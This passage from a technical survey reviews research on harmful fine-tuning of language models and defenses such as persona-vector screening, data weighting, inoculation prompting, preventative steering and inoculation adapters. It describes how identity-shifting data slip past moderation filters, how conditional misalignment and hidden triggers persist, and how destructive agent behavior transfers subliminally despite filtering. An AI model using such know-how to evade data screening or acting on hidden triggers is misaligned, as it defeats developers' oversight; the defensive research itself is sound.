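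Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + βΦ⁻¹(p_in),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. With α = −1 and β = 0.6, for instance, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions would give them to 16% of questions about home repairs. At 84% on medical questions, the second figure would be 34%.

For each of 14 topic pairs, a single line fitted all five models across many training settings, with R² of at least 0.9. Predictions for a model left out of the fit were less accurate, with a median R² of 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe answers. We would expect this regularity if training strengthened a single disposition that then appeared on other topics. The content of the answers also matters, because harmless versions of the same datasets do not cause comparable misalignment (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026, *The Unequal Influence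 of Bad Advice*).

### Identity-shifting data

Identity-shifting data train a model to describe itself as a different kind of assistant, usually one that puts obedience first. The requests in the data can all be harmless.

In the best-known case, from 2023, Qi and colleagues wrote ten examples that presented the model as an absolutely obedient agent, then fine-tuned two models on them. The share of harmful test instructions that received the worst grade of answer rose from 0% to as much as 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% for Llama 2 7B Chat. Newer models are less susceptible.

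Content filters can miss such data because they check whether a request or an answer is harmful in itself, and an obliging answer to a harmless request isn't. The harm appears only later, when the model is equally obliging about something dangerous. Qi and colleagues tried several moderation tools, including a GPT-4 judge, and none flagged any of the ten examples. On an openly harmful dataset, the same judge had flagged all 100 examples, while OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged only 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers.

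A filter can do better if its instructions describe what to look for. In *Attack via Overfitting*, Xie, Song and Luo (2025) gave GPT-4.1-mini instructions written specifically for fine-tuning data, and it identified the obedient-agent examples as meant to make a model answer anything. But the dataset was already known, so the test doesn't show how well the same instructions would work on a disposition their writers had not anticipated.

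### Does the new identity cause the harm?

The model's adoption of a new identity does not alone explain the 2023 result. Xie and colleagues found that the attack's success rate on Llama 2 7B could fall from 78% to 8% when they altered the dataset without changing its meaning, even though both versions described the same obedient agent. They interpret such attacks as a form of the spurious forgetting that Zheng and colleagues described, in which the model keeps its knowledge but stops applying it to harmful requests.

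The amount and style of training matter too. With less training on the same ten examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose by only 7.3 points, and Kim and colleagues' gentler settings eliminated the effect on Llama 2. These results don't rule out a learned identity, since a model might need enough training of the right kind to acquire one. But they mean that the text of the examples determines only part of the outcome. A reviewer who judged Xie's two datasets by their meaning would have to rate them the same, although one was far more dangerous.

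The identity reading is further complicated because Qi and colleagues kept the description of the obedient agent in the test prompts and worded the requests like the training examples. The same description did not make the models obey before fine-tuning, so the training clearly changed something. However, the models may have learned to obey only when a prompt described them as obedient, rather than in every conversation. That would resemble the conditional misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found, and a safety test without the description might have missed it.

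### How to build a persona vector

Since text can be misleading, another approach is to measure an example's effect inside the model. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated way to do this for any trait someone can define in words.

Suppose the trait is sycophancy. The procedure starts from a short definition and generates pairs of contrasting prompts, one that encourages flattery and one that discourages it. The model answers under both, which produces one set of sycophantic answers and one set of ordinary ones. The developer records the model's activations at a chosen layer while it processes each answer, then averages them within each set. The persona vector is the difference between the two averages:

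v = mean(a | trait) − mean(a | no trait).

Features the two sets share, such as being in English, largely cancel, so what remains should reflect the trait. To check this, the developer can add v to the activations while the model writes and see whether its answers become more sycophantic. In Anthropic's tests, adding the vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts) increased the corresponding trait in the model's answers.

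*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) tested whether any sufficiently large push would change OLMo 3's behavior. It compared persona vectors with random directions and with vectors built from the same answers after randomly flipping their labels. The persona vectors changed the traits 3 to 10 times as much as either control.

To screen a training example, the developer compares its answer y with the answer y′ that the model would have given to the same prompt x. The score is the projection difference,

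v·[a(x, y) − a(x, y′)].

Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8), the activation for the training answer is (2, 3), and the activation for the model's own answer is (1, 1). The projections onto v are 3.6 and 1.4, so the score is their difference, 2.2. If the model's own answer had also projected to 3.6, the score would be zero however sycophantic the training answer was, because the model would already be answering that way.

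### How well the scores predict the result of training

Anthropic tested these scores on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B and reports that they predicted well which of its purpose-built datasets would produce which trait. It also scored examples from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of about a million real conversations, and trained models on the highest-scoring examples, the lowest-scoring examples or a random sample. Models trained on the highest-scoring examples showed the trait most strongly, and those trained on the lowest-scoring examples usually showed it least.

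The pattern held even after a language model had removed every example it flagged as openly showing the trait. The examples this filter missed included requests for romantic or sexual roleplay, which scored high for sycophancy, and answers to vague questions, which promoted hallucination. The second case makes sense because a model that answers a vague question confidently has to fill in details the user never gave. The filter can miss such an answer because it need not contain a false statement.

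An independent test gave more mixed results. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) used four datasets, each with a different kind of bad example making up half the data: misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong answers to school math problems. The researchers ranked the examples, removed the highest-ranked ones and retrained the models. The projection difference worked well for opinions and medical advice, where it beat influence functions, which take much more compute and estimate how the trained model would change if an example had more or less weight. It was less reliable on the math data, where a simpler score that leaves out the model's own answer, v·a(x, y), sometimes failed completely.

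Failing to screen out wrong math answers is troubling because Anthropic found that training on them can make a model evil, sycophantic and prone to hallucination. Someone reading the data would be unlikely to suspect this effect.

The mathematics suggests why the scores get worse. Kowal and colleagues start from the effect that training on one example has on the model's activation along v when it answers a test question. Ignoring the curvature of the loss, they write this effect as

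vᵀMg,

where g is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations, and the matrix M describes how a change learned on the training prompt carries over to the test prompt. Replacing M with the identity matrix, and g with the difference between the two answers' activations, gives the projection difference. The shortcut therefore assumes that the change carries over unaltered. That is plausible when both prompts ask for advice, but much less so when one is a sum and the other is a question about the model's wishes.

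Kowal and colleagues' own method, also called Concept Influence, keeps the full calculation and did best on all four datasets, but it is slower. For 1,000 examples, it took 1,170 seconds, compared with 142 for the projection difference and 57 for the simpler score. Its time excludes estimating the curvature of the loss.

Screening also worked on ordinary data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen 2 base model on OpenAssistant, a public set of conversations written by volunteers. Training on the full dataset raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score, on a 0-to-100 scale, from about 0.5 to 2.3. When they kept only the 5% of examples ranked safest by the simpler score, instruction following still reached 67 and the evil score was 0.8. Screening therefore prevented most of the harm, though the harm was small to begin with.

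### Harmful examples are not equally harmful

A filter that sorts examples into harmful and harmless treats all the harmful ones alike. To test whether this is reasonable, Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which made about 45% of its answers to unrelated test questions misaligned. They then ranked the examples using influence functions, removed a fifth of them and retrained the model.

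| Examples removed (20%) | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Random | About 45% |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful, according to the classifier WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful, according to WildGuard | About 47% |

Some bad advice evidently does more damage than the rest, and harmfulness ratings only partly reflect the difference. WildGuard did much better when half of the advice was good. It separated good advice from bad almost perfectly, and filtering by its ratings changed the misalignment rate about as much as filtering by influence. An ordinary classifier may therefore be enough when a dataset mixes harmful and harmless examples and the harm is visible in the text.

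Training on a random 5% of the bad advice, about 300 examples, produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of it. A filter that removed 95% of a dataset made up entirely of bad advice might therefore not reduce misalignment at all. The remaining bad examples would probably do less damage if they were mixed with many good ones, but the experiment did not test this.

The most influential examples also differed between models. Scores computed on one model helped filter data for another, but they worked best on the original model. For the best results, a company with several models would have to screen the same data separately for each.

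### Reducing the weight of harmful examples during training

A filter keeps or rejects each example before training begins. Some methods instead give every example a weight and adjust it during training. *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, October 2025) introduced one such method, the Bayesian data scheduler, which adjusts the weights using stored safety examples.

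At each step, the model trains on the safety examples and on the user's examples together, and each user example i has a share s_i of the total weight. The shares come from adjustable numbers w_i:

s_i = exp(w_i)/Σ_k exp(w_k).

Leaving out random noise and constants, the scheduler then changes each number by

w_i ← w_i − ηs_i(ℓ_i − ℓ_avg),

where ℓ_i is the model's loss on the example and ℓ_avg is the weighted average loss. Examples that the model finds harder than average lose weight and the others gain it. Because the model is also learning to refuse harmful requests, it should find harmful answers hard to fit.

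Suppose a harmless example with a loss of 1 and a harmful one with a loss of 3 start with equal shares. The average loss is 2. With η = 1, w rises by 0.5 for the harmless example and falls by 0.5 for the harmful one, so their shares become 73% and 27%. The comparison with the average is essential, because in a version that used each loss on its own, all the weights fell together and the model did not learn its task.

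Hu and colleagues compared the scheduler with Booster, which prepares a model for harmful fine-tuning by simulating it. To test identity shifting, they put an identity-shifting prompt before every fine-tuning example.

| Harmful share of the data | ASR, Booster | ASR, scheduler | Task accuracy, Booster | Task accuracy, scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16.2% | 1.6% | 92.4% | 93.0% |
| 30% | 48.4% | 1.5% | 92.2% | 93.5% |
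| 60% | 77.4% | 1.5% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| 80% | 77.4% | 1.7% | 91.2% | 92.1% |

The scheduler's strong results don't show that it would have stopped the 2023 attack. In this test, the identity prompt was added to data that still contained openly harmful answers, whereas the ten examples from 2023 contained only harmless requests with obliging answers. A safety-trained model might well fit those examples easily, and the scheduler would then give them more weight.

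It is also unclear how much of the protection comes from the weighting. In a separate test with 30% harmful data, the attack success rate was 78.1% without the safety examples, 11.2% with them but no weighting, and 1.2% with both. Most of the improvement came from the safety examples, which are a form of supervised replay. The weighting also depends on them, because a model that isn't learning to refuse has no particular difficulty with harmful answers.

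The scheduler did far better than two filters that delete examples. With 10% harmful data, the attack success rate was 33.7% without a filter, 35.2% with a language model judging each example, and 27.6% with a filter based on activations, so the language model's judgments apparently didn't help. Hu and colleagues attribute the filters' results to the harmful examples they missed, which fits with how few bad examples Paulo and colleagues needed.

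For companies that screen many datasets, Hu and colleagues also trained a small network to predict each example's weight from the example itself. The network learned from movie reviews mixed with harmful data, then assigned weights to a news dataset it wasn't trained on. A model trained with those weights had an attack success rate (ASR) of 2.8%.

### False alarms

Screening can also discard or down-weight data that the customer needs. In the comparison above, the language model's filter lowered task accuracy from 93.1% to 90.0%, which Hu and colleagues attribute to its deletion of harmless examples. The scheduler avoided this drop in accuracy, but the model it produced refused 21% of the harmless prompts in XSTest outright and another 2% in part. Because the scheduler uses loss, it could also wrongly flag unusual but legitimate material, such as text in a rare language, which can be as hard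 to fit as a harmful answer.

When harmful examples are rare, a filter can flag more harmless examples than harmful ones. Suppose 2% of 10,000 examples are harmful, and a filter catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It flags 190 harmful examples and 490 harmless ones, so only 28% of the examples it removes are harmful. Losing the harmless ones may not matter much for general conversation data, where Kowal and colleagues could discard 95% of the examples without losing any measured ability. It matters more to a customer with a few hundred specialized examples, or to one whose product depends on a flagged behavior. For example, a company that trains a model to write romantic fiction may want to keep roleplay that scores high for sycophancy.

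An example can also be dangerous under one training method and fairly safe under another. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which LoRA training on insecure code activated a misaligned persona in a 32-billion-parameter model, while full fine-tuning on the same data did not. Mukherjee and colleagues found that training only the last three layers made unsafe behavior spread less to other topics than training only the first three. A score computed only from the data and the original model cannot reflect these choices.

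### Harm that no single example carries

Screening ranks examples, so it only works if some are worse than others. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a case where the examples hardly seem to differ in this way. They studied preference training, in which a model sees two answers to the same prompt and learns to favor one. OLMo 3's developers had used about 260,000 such pairs. In nearly half, the favored answer came from a large Qwen model and the rejected one from a very small one, simply because larger models tend to write better answers.

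The large model also happened to be 22.5 times as likely as the small one to abandon a correct answer when a user objected. After preference training, OLMo 3 did this 32% of the time, up from 12%. Only 11 conversations in the training data contained a factual correction by the user, and the model did not give up a correct answer in any of them. When the researchers trained on the pairs from the two Qwen models with the favored answer reversed, the rate fell to 0.6%. OLMo 3 had evidently learned a consistent difference between the two models that was too small to see in any one pair.

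Blank and colleagues filtered out up to 60,000 of 260,000 training pairs using a method that reliably reduces other unwanted behaviors, but it had little effect on sycophancy. If every pair pushes the model slightly in the same direction, removing 60,000 leaves 77% of the total effect. The problem is probably milder in ordinary fine-tuning, because training on the favored answers alone produced less than half of the increase in sycophancy.

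Another kind of hidden signal does affect ordinary fine-tuning. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from text written by another model with the same starting weights, even when the text is unrelated to the trait. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found this effect with faithful paraphrases. The trained model's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 points after training on paraphrases of unrelated text, and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted the preference.

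The same can happen with more serious traits. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) studied AI agents trained on the recorded actions of an agent that preferred destructive commands. Keyword filtering had removed those commands from the records. A language model then checked the remaining 1,200 records and removed one. The average rate of destructive behavior did not fall (35.5% before this check, 41.8% after), although results varied greatly between training runs.

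A developer in this position would do better to ask where the data came from. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests recording which model generated the data and testing that model for unwanted traits. The evidence that traits transfer through generated data comes mainly from pairs of models with the same origin, so data written by people or by an unrelated model may carry less risk.

### Traits that nobody thought to measure

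Testing the model that wrote the data still requires some idea of what to test for. Persona vectors have the same limitation, because the procedure begins with a definition of the trait. A developer who screens for evil, sycophancy and hallucination will learn nothing about a tendency to hide mistakes, for example. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that the standard procedure failed to produce a usable vector even for some well-defined traits, though the researchers could take one from a related fine-tuned model.

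Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, propose a way to find a trait without naming it. Suppose one model, the teacher, has written several datasets on different tasks. A hidden trait of the teacher should leave much the same mark whichever dataset another model trains on, while the skills that the model learns should vary from task to task. The researchers therefore fine-tune the same starting model on each dataset separately and record the changes in its weights, Δ_1 to Δ_m. They then compute

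u = S⁻¹Δ_avg,

where Δ_avg is the average change and S is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the changes differ from one another. Multiplying by S⁻¹ shrinks the directions in which the datasets disagree.

Suppose the average change is 1 along the trait direction, with a variance of 0.01, and 5 along a skill direction, with a variance of 4. The average change points mostly along the skill direction. Dividing each part by its variance gives 100 for the trait and 1.25 for the skill, so u points almost exactly along the trait direction. The developer can then amplify the model's change along u and read its output. If the model brings up owls in unrelated conversations, the trait is a fondness for owls, and the developer can remove that direction from the weights.

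On Qwen 2.5 7B, the method found hidden animal preferences in data from seven tasks and suppressed them with almost no loss of task performance. It is unclear whether it would work for a harmful disposition. The formula returns a direction even if the teacher has no hidden trait, so someone still has to interpret the result. The method also needs several varied datasets from the same teacher and a separate fine-tuning run on each, so a fine-tuning service that receives a single dataset from a customer can't use it.

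## Changing what the model learns from the same data

Screening helps little when most examples teach something useful and something harmful at once. A collection of programming answers, for instance, may show good documentation habits and also contain security holes. Several defenses therefore keep the examples but add an instruction, a vector or an extra set of weights that produces the bad behavior during training, then remove it afterward. Because the addition already produces the behavior, training puts less pressure on the model to behave that way by default.

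This presupposes that the data teach a disposition and that the developer can say roughly which one.

### The educational-purpose control

A 2025 control experiment changed what models learned from the same answers by rewriting only the requests. Dubiński and colleagues recount that the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment first trained models on ordinary coding requests answered with insecure code, and the models became broadly misaligned. The researchers then kept the answers but rewrote the requests so that users explicitly asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Models trained on this version showed no broad misalignment in the original tests. The researchers suggested that insecure code implies a malicious assistant when it answers an ordinary request, but not when a teacher has asked for it.

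Like Giordani's gradient measurements, this result is hard to explain by disturbance alone, because the code in the answers was the same. The educational models still wrote insecure code about as often as the others, so they had learned from the data, but they differed in how far the behavior spread.

A later retest by Dubiński's group weakened the result somewhat. When the test questions were given an educational framing, GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, though they almost never did on the standard questions. The rate for GPT-4o models with the same framing was only 0.3%. In GPT-4.1, the stated educational purpose had apparently confined the misalignment to prompts that resembled the training data.

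### How inoculation prompting works

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, describe a general method that they believe also explains the educational control. The developer names the unwanted behavior and writes a short instruction that would bring it out, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The instruction goes in front of every training prompt, and the answers stay as they are. For a prompt x, an answer y and an instruction c, the training loss changes from −log π(y|x) to

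−log π(y|c, x).

Fine-tuning then proceeds as usual, and people use the finished model without the instruction.

A small calculation shows why this might work. Suppose the model gives a bad answer with probability σ(z), and z starts at −4, so the probability is 1.8%. Training on the loss −log σ(z) raises z, and the gradient has magnitude 1 − σ(z), or 0.98. If the instruction adds 6 to z, the probability during training starts at 88% and the gradient's magnitude is only 0.12. Training therefore changes the weights much less, and z stays close to −4 when the instruction is removed. An instruction unrelated to the behavior adds 0 to z, so the magnitude stays at 0.98.

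Tan and colleagues demonstrated the method on Qwen 2.5 7B, using math answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included an instruction to respond in Spanish, the model later answered 75% of test questions in capitalized English and none in lower-case Spanish. When the instruction was to use capitals instead, it answered 96% in lower-case Spanish. Neither combination appeared in the training data. The effect depended on the test prompt, and only 35% of answers were in capitalized English when that prompt did not include a request to be concise.

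The instruction about a malicious assistant also substantially reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets. One contained insecure code, another contained reward hacking (satisfying the measure of success without doing the task), and the third contained only odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Tan's group suggests that the model still associates such answers with malice, which would explain why an instruction about malice helps. This is a guess, but the result shows that harmless content can teach the model a disposition that inoculation reduces.

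Models inoculated against malice still had the narrow habits of writing insecure code and preferring odd things. A developer who also wants secure code would have to inoculate against insecure code separately.

In a parallel paper with the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models still learn the useful part of flawed data. They fine-tuned a Qwen 2 base model on programming solutions that all cheated by hard-coding the answer to the visible test. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model solved more problems correctly than before training. It presumably learned the format and syntax from the cheating examples.

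### The instruction has to fit the behavior

Any fixed instruction might work, because the model could learn to misbehave when that instruction is present. Several experiments tested this possibility.

Tan and colleagues compared four instructions on the insecure-code data. The two that described the behavior reduced misalignment. One described the assistant as malicious, and the other described its code as often containing subtle errors. A meaningless trigger phrase did not reduce misalignment, and neither did a placebo with nearly the same wording as the second instruction but without the part about errors.

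In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 7B on openly evil advice and had a language model score the results for evil from 0 to 100. Without a defense, the score was about 92. Adding random sentences to the training prompts left the score at 97% of that level, and adding neutral instructions left it at 95%. Instructions to be evil, drawn at random from a set of three, reduced it to about a third. Instructions to be sycophantic reduced it to 66% on average, but scores for individual instructions ranged from 12 to 84, so describing the wrong trait sometimes works.

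Whether an instruction protects a model during fine-tuning can depend on what the model has already learned the instruction means. In another of Tan's experiments, a model first learned that "You are Alice" calls for German and "You are Bob" calls for Spanish. The researchers then trained it on German answers with "You are Alice" in the prompt, and it continued to speak Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the first stage, the model spoke German as Bob too. A similar experiment with capital letters in place of German had a weaker effect.

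Wichers and colleagues propose testing candidate instructions on the model before training and choosing the one that brings out the unwanted behavior most strongly. The correlation between how strongly an instruction brought out the behavior and how well it later protected the model was 0.57 for cheating with a Mixtral model, 0.57 for sycophancy, 0.69 for toxic replies and 0.90 for relying on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. But some instructions protected the Qwen 2 base model from learning to cheat even though none had made it cheat before training. The model may have learned to follow instructions early enough in the same training run for the inoculation to take effect.

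The exact wording also matters more than the simple account would predict. Telling a model to "behave" as if the user's solution were correct reduced sycophancy much more than telling it to "respond" that way. Calling the assistant malicious prevented nearly all misalignment from insecure code, while calling it evil prevented much less. When a dataset contained a hidden signal that taught the model to love owls, an instruction to hate owls worked as an inoculation, but an instruction to love birds did not. The owl instruction seems to have worked more because it contained the word "owl" than because it explained the preference.

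Some of the protection that other studies attribute to inoculation may come only from testing the model in an unfamiliar setting. Grant's group found that most of the evil behavior that remained after inoculation disappeared when the system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation) differed between training and testing. Scores also fell for several of the irrelevant additions. An inoculated model can misbehave again when a prompt resembles the inoculation instruction, which is a form of conditional misalignment.

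### Side effects and a more selective version

Inoculation trains a model to comply with a request to behave badly, so it could make the model more willing to comply with such requests in general. Wichers and colleagues found some evidence of this in two of their six models. After inoculation, both showed the unwanted behavior more often when explicitly asked for it, and one also complied more often with unrelated harmful requests. Tan and colleagues saw a slight increase in harmful answers that was not statistically significant. This is a serious weakness for a developer whose main concern is refusals, and both groups suggest addressing it with ordinary safety training.

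Preliminary tests by Wichers and colleagues suggested that inoculation also works less well in longer training runs. This may be because training changes how the model understands the instruction. The small calculation is consistent with this result, because the force on z is weaker but never reaches zero.

Inoculating every example also means the model never sees the wanted behavior without the instruction, so it may show that behavior less often in normal use. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, avoid this by leaving the instruction off some clean examples, which show only the wanted behavior. They assume the developer can identify a few of these, 5% of the data in their main tests. The clean examples appear under varied ordinary prompts and are repeated until they make up a quarter of the training run. All other examples receive the inoculation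 instruction.

In six combinations of models and traits, this version allowed less unwanted behavior than ordinary inoculation did, and on average it preserved more wanted behavior. It also led to less emergent misalignment on all three datasets of harmful advice. Repeating the clean examples explained only part of the improvement, because the results improved less when the researchers repeated them just as often but inoculated every example.

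The clean examples act much like replay, but they come from the same kind of task as the mixed ones. This makes it hard for a model to behave well on the replayed prompts but badly on the user's, since the main difference between them is the instruction. Putting a mixed example among the clean ones trains the bad behavior under an ordinary prompt and noticeably weakens the protection. Inoculating a clean example does little harm, so a developer who is unsure about an example should inoculate it.

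### Preventative steering

Preventative steering supplies the bad trait through the model's activations. During training, the developer adds the trait's persona vector v at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv.

Here h is the model's activation at that layer and α sets the strength. After training, the developer removes v.

Anthropic compares preventative steering to a vaccine. Its researchers trained Qwen and Llama models on data that would otherwise have made them evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. They report that preventative steering kept these traits low, with little or no loss on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. They also tried training normally and then subtracting the vector whenever the model was in use, which reversed the traits too but made the model less capable. Steering during training has a considerable advantage here, because the finished model runs without any interference.

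Grant and colleagues' replication had more mixed results on the trait scores. At α = 2, steering lowered the evil score from 34.3 to 1.3 on moderately evil data and from 91.7 to 33.3 on intensely evil data, but the hallucination score fell only from 99.3 to 86.0. The direction of the vector matters, as the wording of an instruction does. Steering with a random vector of the same length left 98% of the evil score, and steering with a sycophancy vector left 95%.

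### Inoculation and steering compared

To compare the methods fairly, Grant and colleagues looked for settings with similar side effects. They rewrote the evil answers in capital letters and measured how much the model learned this harmless use of capitals under each defense. They chose three alternating instructions for inoculation and α = 2 for steering. The table gives results for Qwen 2.5 7B. In its last row, a positive number means that training pushes the activations further toward evil.

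| Measure | No defense | Inoculation | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in capitals after training on capitalized evil data | 99.4% | 54.8% | 50.8% |
| Evil score after training on intensely evil data | 91.7 | 31.6 | 33.3 |
| Effect of the defense on the score of a model that was already evil | – | −0.7 | −61.0 |
| Loss on the evil data at the start of training | 3.703 | 3.358 | 3.968 |
| Cosine between the training signal and the evil vector | 0.0122 | 0.0023 | −0.0214 |

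At these settings, both methods prevented about two thirds of the evil behavior but also blocked nearly half of the harmless habit of writing in capitals. Stronger settings prevented almost all of the evil behavior but blocked the capitals as well. This is much less selective than the Spanish example suggests, partly because Grant's group trained the model to predict the prompts as well as the answers, which makes inoculation suppress accompanying traits more strongly.

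The usual explanation for both inoculation and steering is that the addition makes the bad data less surprising, so the model has less to learn from it. The loss figures support this for inoculation. Instructions to be evil lowered the loss on evil answers, while neutral instructions raised it slightly, to 3.831. Steering raised the loss and still protected the model, so the usual explanation can't fully explain why steering works.

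The one-coordinate example helps to show how this is possible. With a vector of strength α, the loss becomes

(k/2)(s + α − 1)²,

and training moves s toward 1 − α. The vector in the earlier example had α = 1, which leaves s at 0. At α = 2, the vector overshoots. The loss at s = 0 is k/2, as high as without a defense, but training now pushes s downward, toward −1. A stronger vector raises the loss further and pushes s down harder.

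Real models follow the same rule in one respect. For the total loss L,

dL/dα = Σ_t v·∇L(h_t),

where the sum runs over all tokens to which the developer adds v. When the loss is at its lowest, the data exert no net push along v, and beyond that point they push against the trait. In Grant's measurements, the loss was lowest at α = 0.75 and the push reversed between 0.5 and 0.75. The example fails in another respect, because it predicts full protection near the lowest loss. The actual evil score was still 63.3 at α = 1 and did not fall to 2.8 until α = 9. Some of the extra loss at α = 2 may also be plain interference, since a random vector of the same length raised the loss almost as much, to 3.938.

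Overshooting would explain why steering can remove a trait the model already has, while inoculation mostly prevents a new one. A single fixed instruction did somewhat better than the alternating set. It lowered a moderately evil model's score by 4.8 points more than training without a defense did, but steering lowered it by 28.2.

To test whether the push along the evil vector matters, Grant and colleagues altered it directly during training. Forcing it to point away from evil at every layer kept the score at 0.5 after one pass over the evil data, compared with 90.0 normally. Forcing it toward evil gave a score of 97.7 even on normal data, though it made the answers much less coherent. But removing the push left the score at 89.6, and removing it under inoculation did not weaken the protection. The direction of the push therefore matters for steering but doesn't fully explain it, and inoculation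 evidently works in some other way. They did not settle whether the changes in loss and in direction reflect the same underlying signal.

Inoculation worked better than steering in some tests, but steering is more promising when a model already has the trait. On Llama 3.1 8B, inoculation lowered the evil score to 0.9, while steering left it at 55.8. On Qwen3 4B, steering only lowered the hallucination score from 99.2 to 98.5, while inoculation lowered it to 56.3.

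### Inoculation adapters

An instruction can only supply behavior that the model will produce on request. A well-trained model may refuse an instruction to write hate speech, and no instruction can bring out a skill that the model lacks. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, June 2026) proposed using a LoRA adapter to supply the behavior instead. A LoRA adapter is a small set of added weights, of the kind used in many of the earlier experiments.

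The researchers first train one adapter on data that show only the unwanted trait. They then attach it to the model, freeze both the adapter and the original weights, and train a second adapter on the user's data. The developer removes the first adapter before deployment and keeps the second. The first adapter's data can come from an unrelated source. In one test, the researchers rewrote 5,000 general conversations to be badly misaligned and used the resulting adapter to protect a model learning from dangerous French-language advice about extreme sports. Matching the first adapter's data to the user's gave no significant improvement.

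An adapter can work when a model cannot or will not follow an inoculation instruction. Riché and colleagues trained models on French answers written in a letter-shifting cipher, hoping that they would learn French without the cipher. Inoculation prompting failed because the models could not use the cipher on request. With the adapter, they learned to speak ordinary French without reliably learning the cipher, although the training answers contained no uncoded French. The adapter also suppressed hate speech in a model that refused the inoculation instruction.

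Averaged over nine tests, the basic adapter suppressed unwanted traits more strongly than inoculation prompting but also kept less of the wanted ones. The uncertainty is too wide to tell how large the advantage is. The adapter's content matters, as it does with instructions. A random adapter of the same size gave about the same result as no defense, and an adapter for an unrelated trait gave only weak protection.

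Discarding the adapter should also leave fewer triggers behind. An inoculated model has learned to misbehave after certain words, and any user can type similar words, but no prompt can reattach A_bad. The researchers tested three sets of models with six kinds of system prompt, none of which asked for bad behavior. Two were neutral (no prompt or an irrelevant one). The other four negated the inoculation instruction, copied its sentence structure, reused its keywords innocently or mentioned the subject of the training data. These four all brought out the unwanted trait in models trained with inoculation prompting, but the researchers found no new triggers in models trained with the basic adapter.

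In two other versions, training adjusts the bad adapter's influence from token to token. These kept more of the wanted trait but left some triggers, especially the version that adjusts both adapters. A developer therefore has to choose between having the model learn more from the data and leaving fewer triggers.

Handwritten prompts cover only triggers that someone thought of, so Riché's group also searched for others with Petri, an automated auditing tool, which held 20 ten-turn conversations with each model. The researchers collected the 50 most damaging prompts per model and tried all of them on every model. These prompts did not make the adapter-trained models significantly more misaligned than the original model. The researchers acknowledge that this is weak evidence that no triggers remain. A feature of the user's data that neither search included could still trigger bad behavior, because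 that data shaped A_task, which stays in the finished model.

### Training models to infer intent

Inoculation changes the apparent reason for a bad answer. Related work trains models to identify the reason behind a request before answering it. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) fine-tunes a model to write down the user's intent first. For disguised harmful requests, a stronger model writes the training examples of this reasoning. The method targets jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals without changing its weights.

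Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, apply the idea to safety classifiers. They selected prompts that an earlier classifier found hard to judge, with an estimated probability of harm between 35% and 65%. People then described what each user was trying to achieve and labeled the prompt safe or harmful, which produced 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts. In the most successful version, the classifier reasons, states an intent and gives a label. Its reward in training is a product,

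R = R_format × R_label × R_length × R_intent,

so a wrong label earns nothing, and a correct label based on a misunderstanding earns less than one based on the right intent. This classifier had the best average score across five safety benchmarks.

A different approach trains the model on trick questions that have little to do with safety. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routine Compliance*, give the example of someone who asks whether to drive or walk to a car wash 50 meters away. A model that considers only the short distance recommends walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. Training on 72,000 questions with similar traps lowered a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's rate of unsafe or borderline answers on one jailbreak benchmark from 59.4% to 50.0%. Ordinary safety training alone lowered it to 37.8%, and trick questions followed by safety training lowered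 it to 25.2%. After training on the trick questions, a smaller Qwen model did slightly worse on that benchmark (39.6%, up from 38.4%) but much better on another.

Researchers have tested inoculation prompting, preventative steering and inoculation adapters on models fine-tuned on harmful data. The results for intent-aware classifiers and trick questions instead come from tests of judging difficult prompts and resisting jailbreaks. These results do not show whether a model that has learned to infer intent keeps that skill, or its refusals, after a customer fine-tunes it on other data. The trick-question model did benefit from a second round of training, but that round taught safety.

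Inferring the user's intent may not prevent emergent misalignment. The users in the insecure-code data and the identity-shifting examples make ordinary requests and mean no harm, so a classifier that judged each request by its intent would correctly call nearly all of them safe. Any suspicious intent belongs to the assistant portrayed in the answers, and the intent-aware methods do not train a model to question the assistant's intent.

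## Defenses against forgetting, tested on data that teach harmful behavior

When the user's data reward harmful behavior, defenses against forgetting should fail in predictable ways. A penalty should preserve safety only while it outweighs that reward, and a penalty that strong should also block useful learning. Gradient projection should prevent only harm that would show up on the stored safety prompts. Replay should protect the model on requests like the stored ones but might leave it harmful on requests like the user's. Experiments on harmful data support most of these predictions, though some results are surprising.

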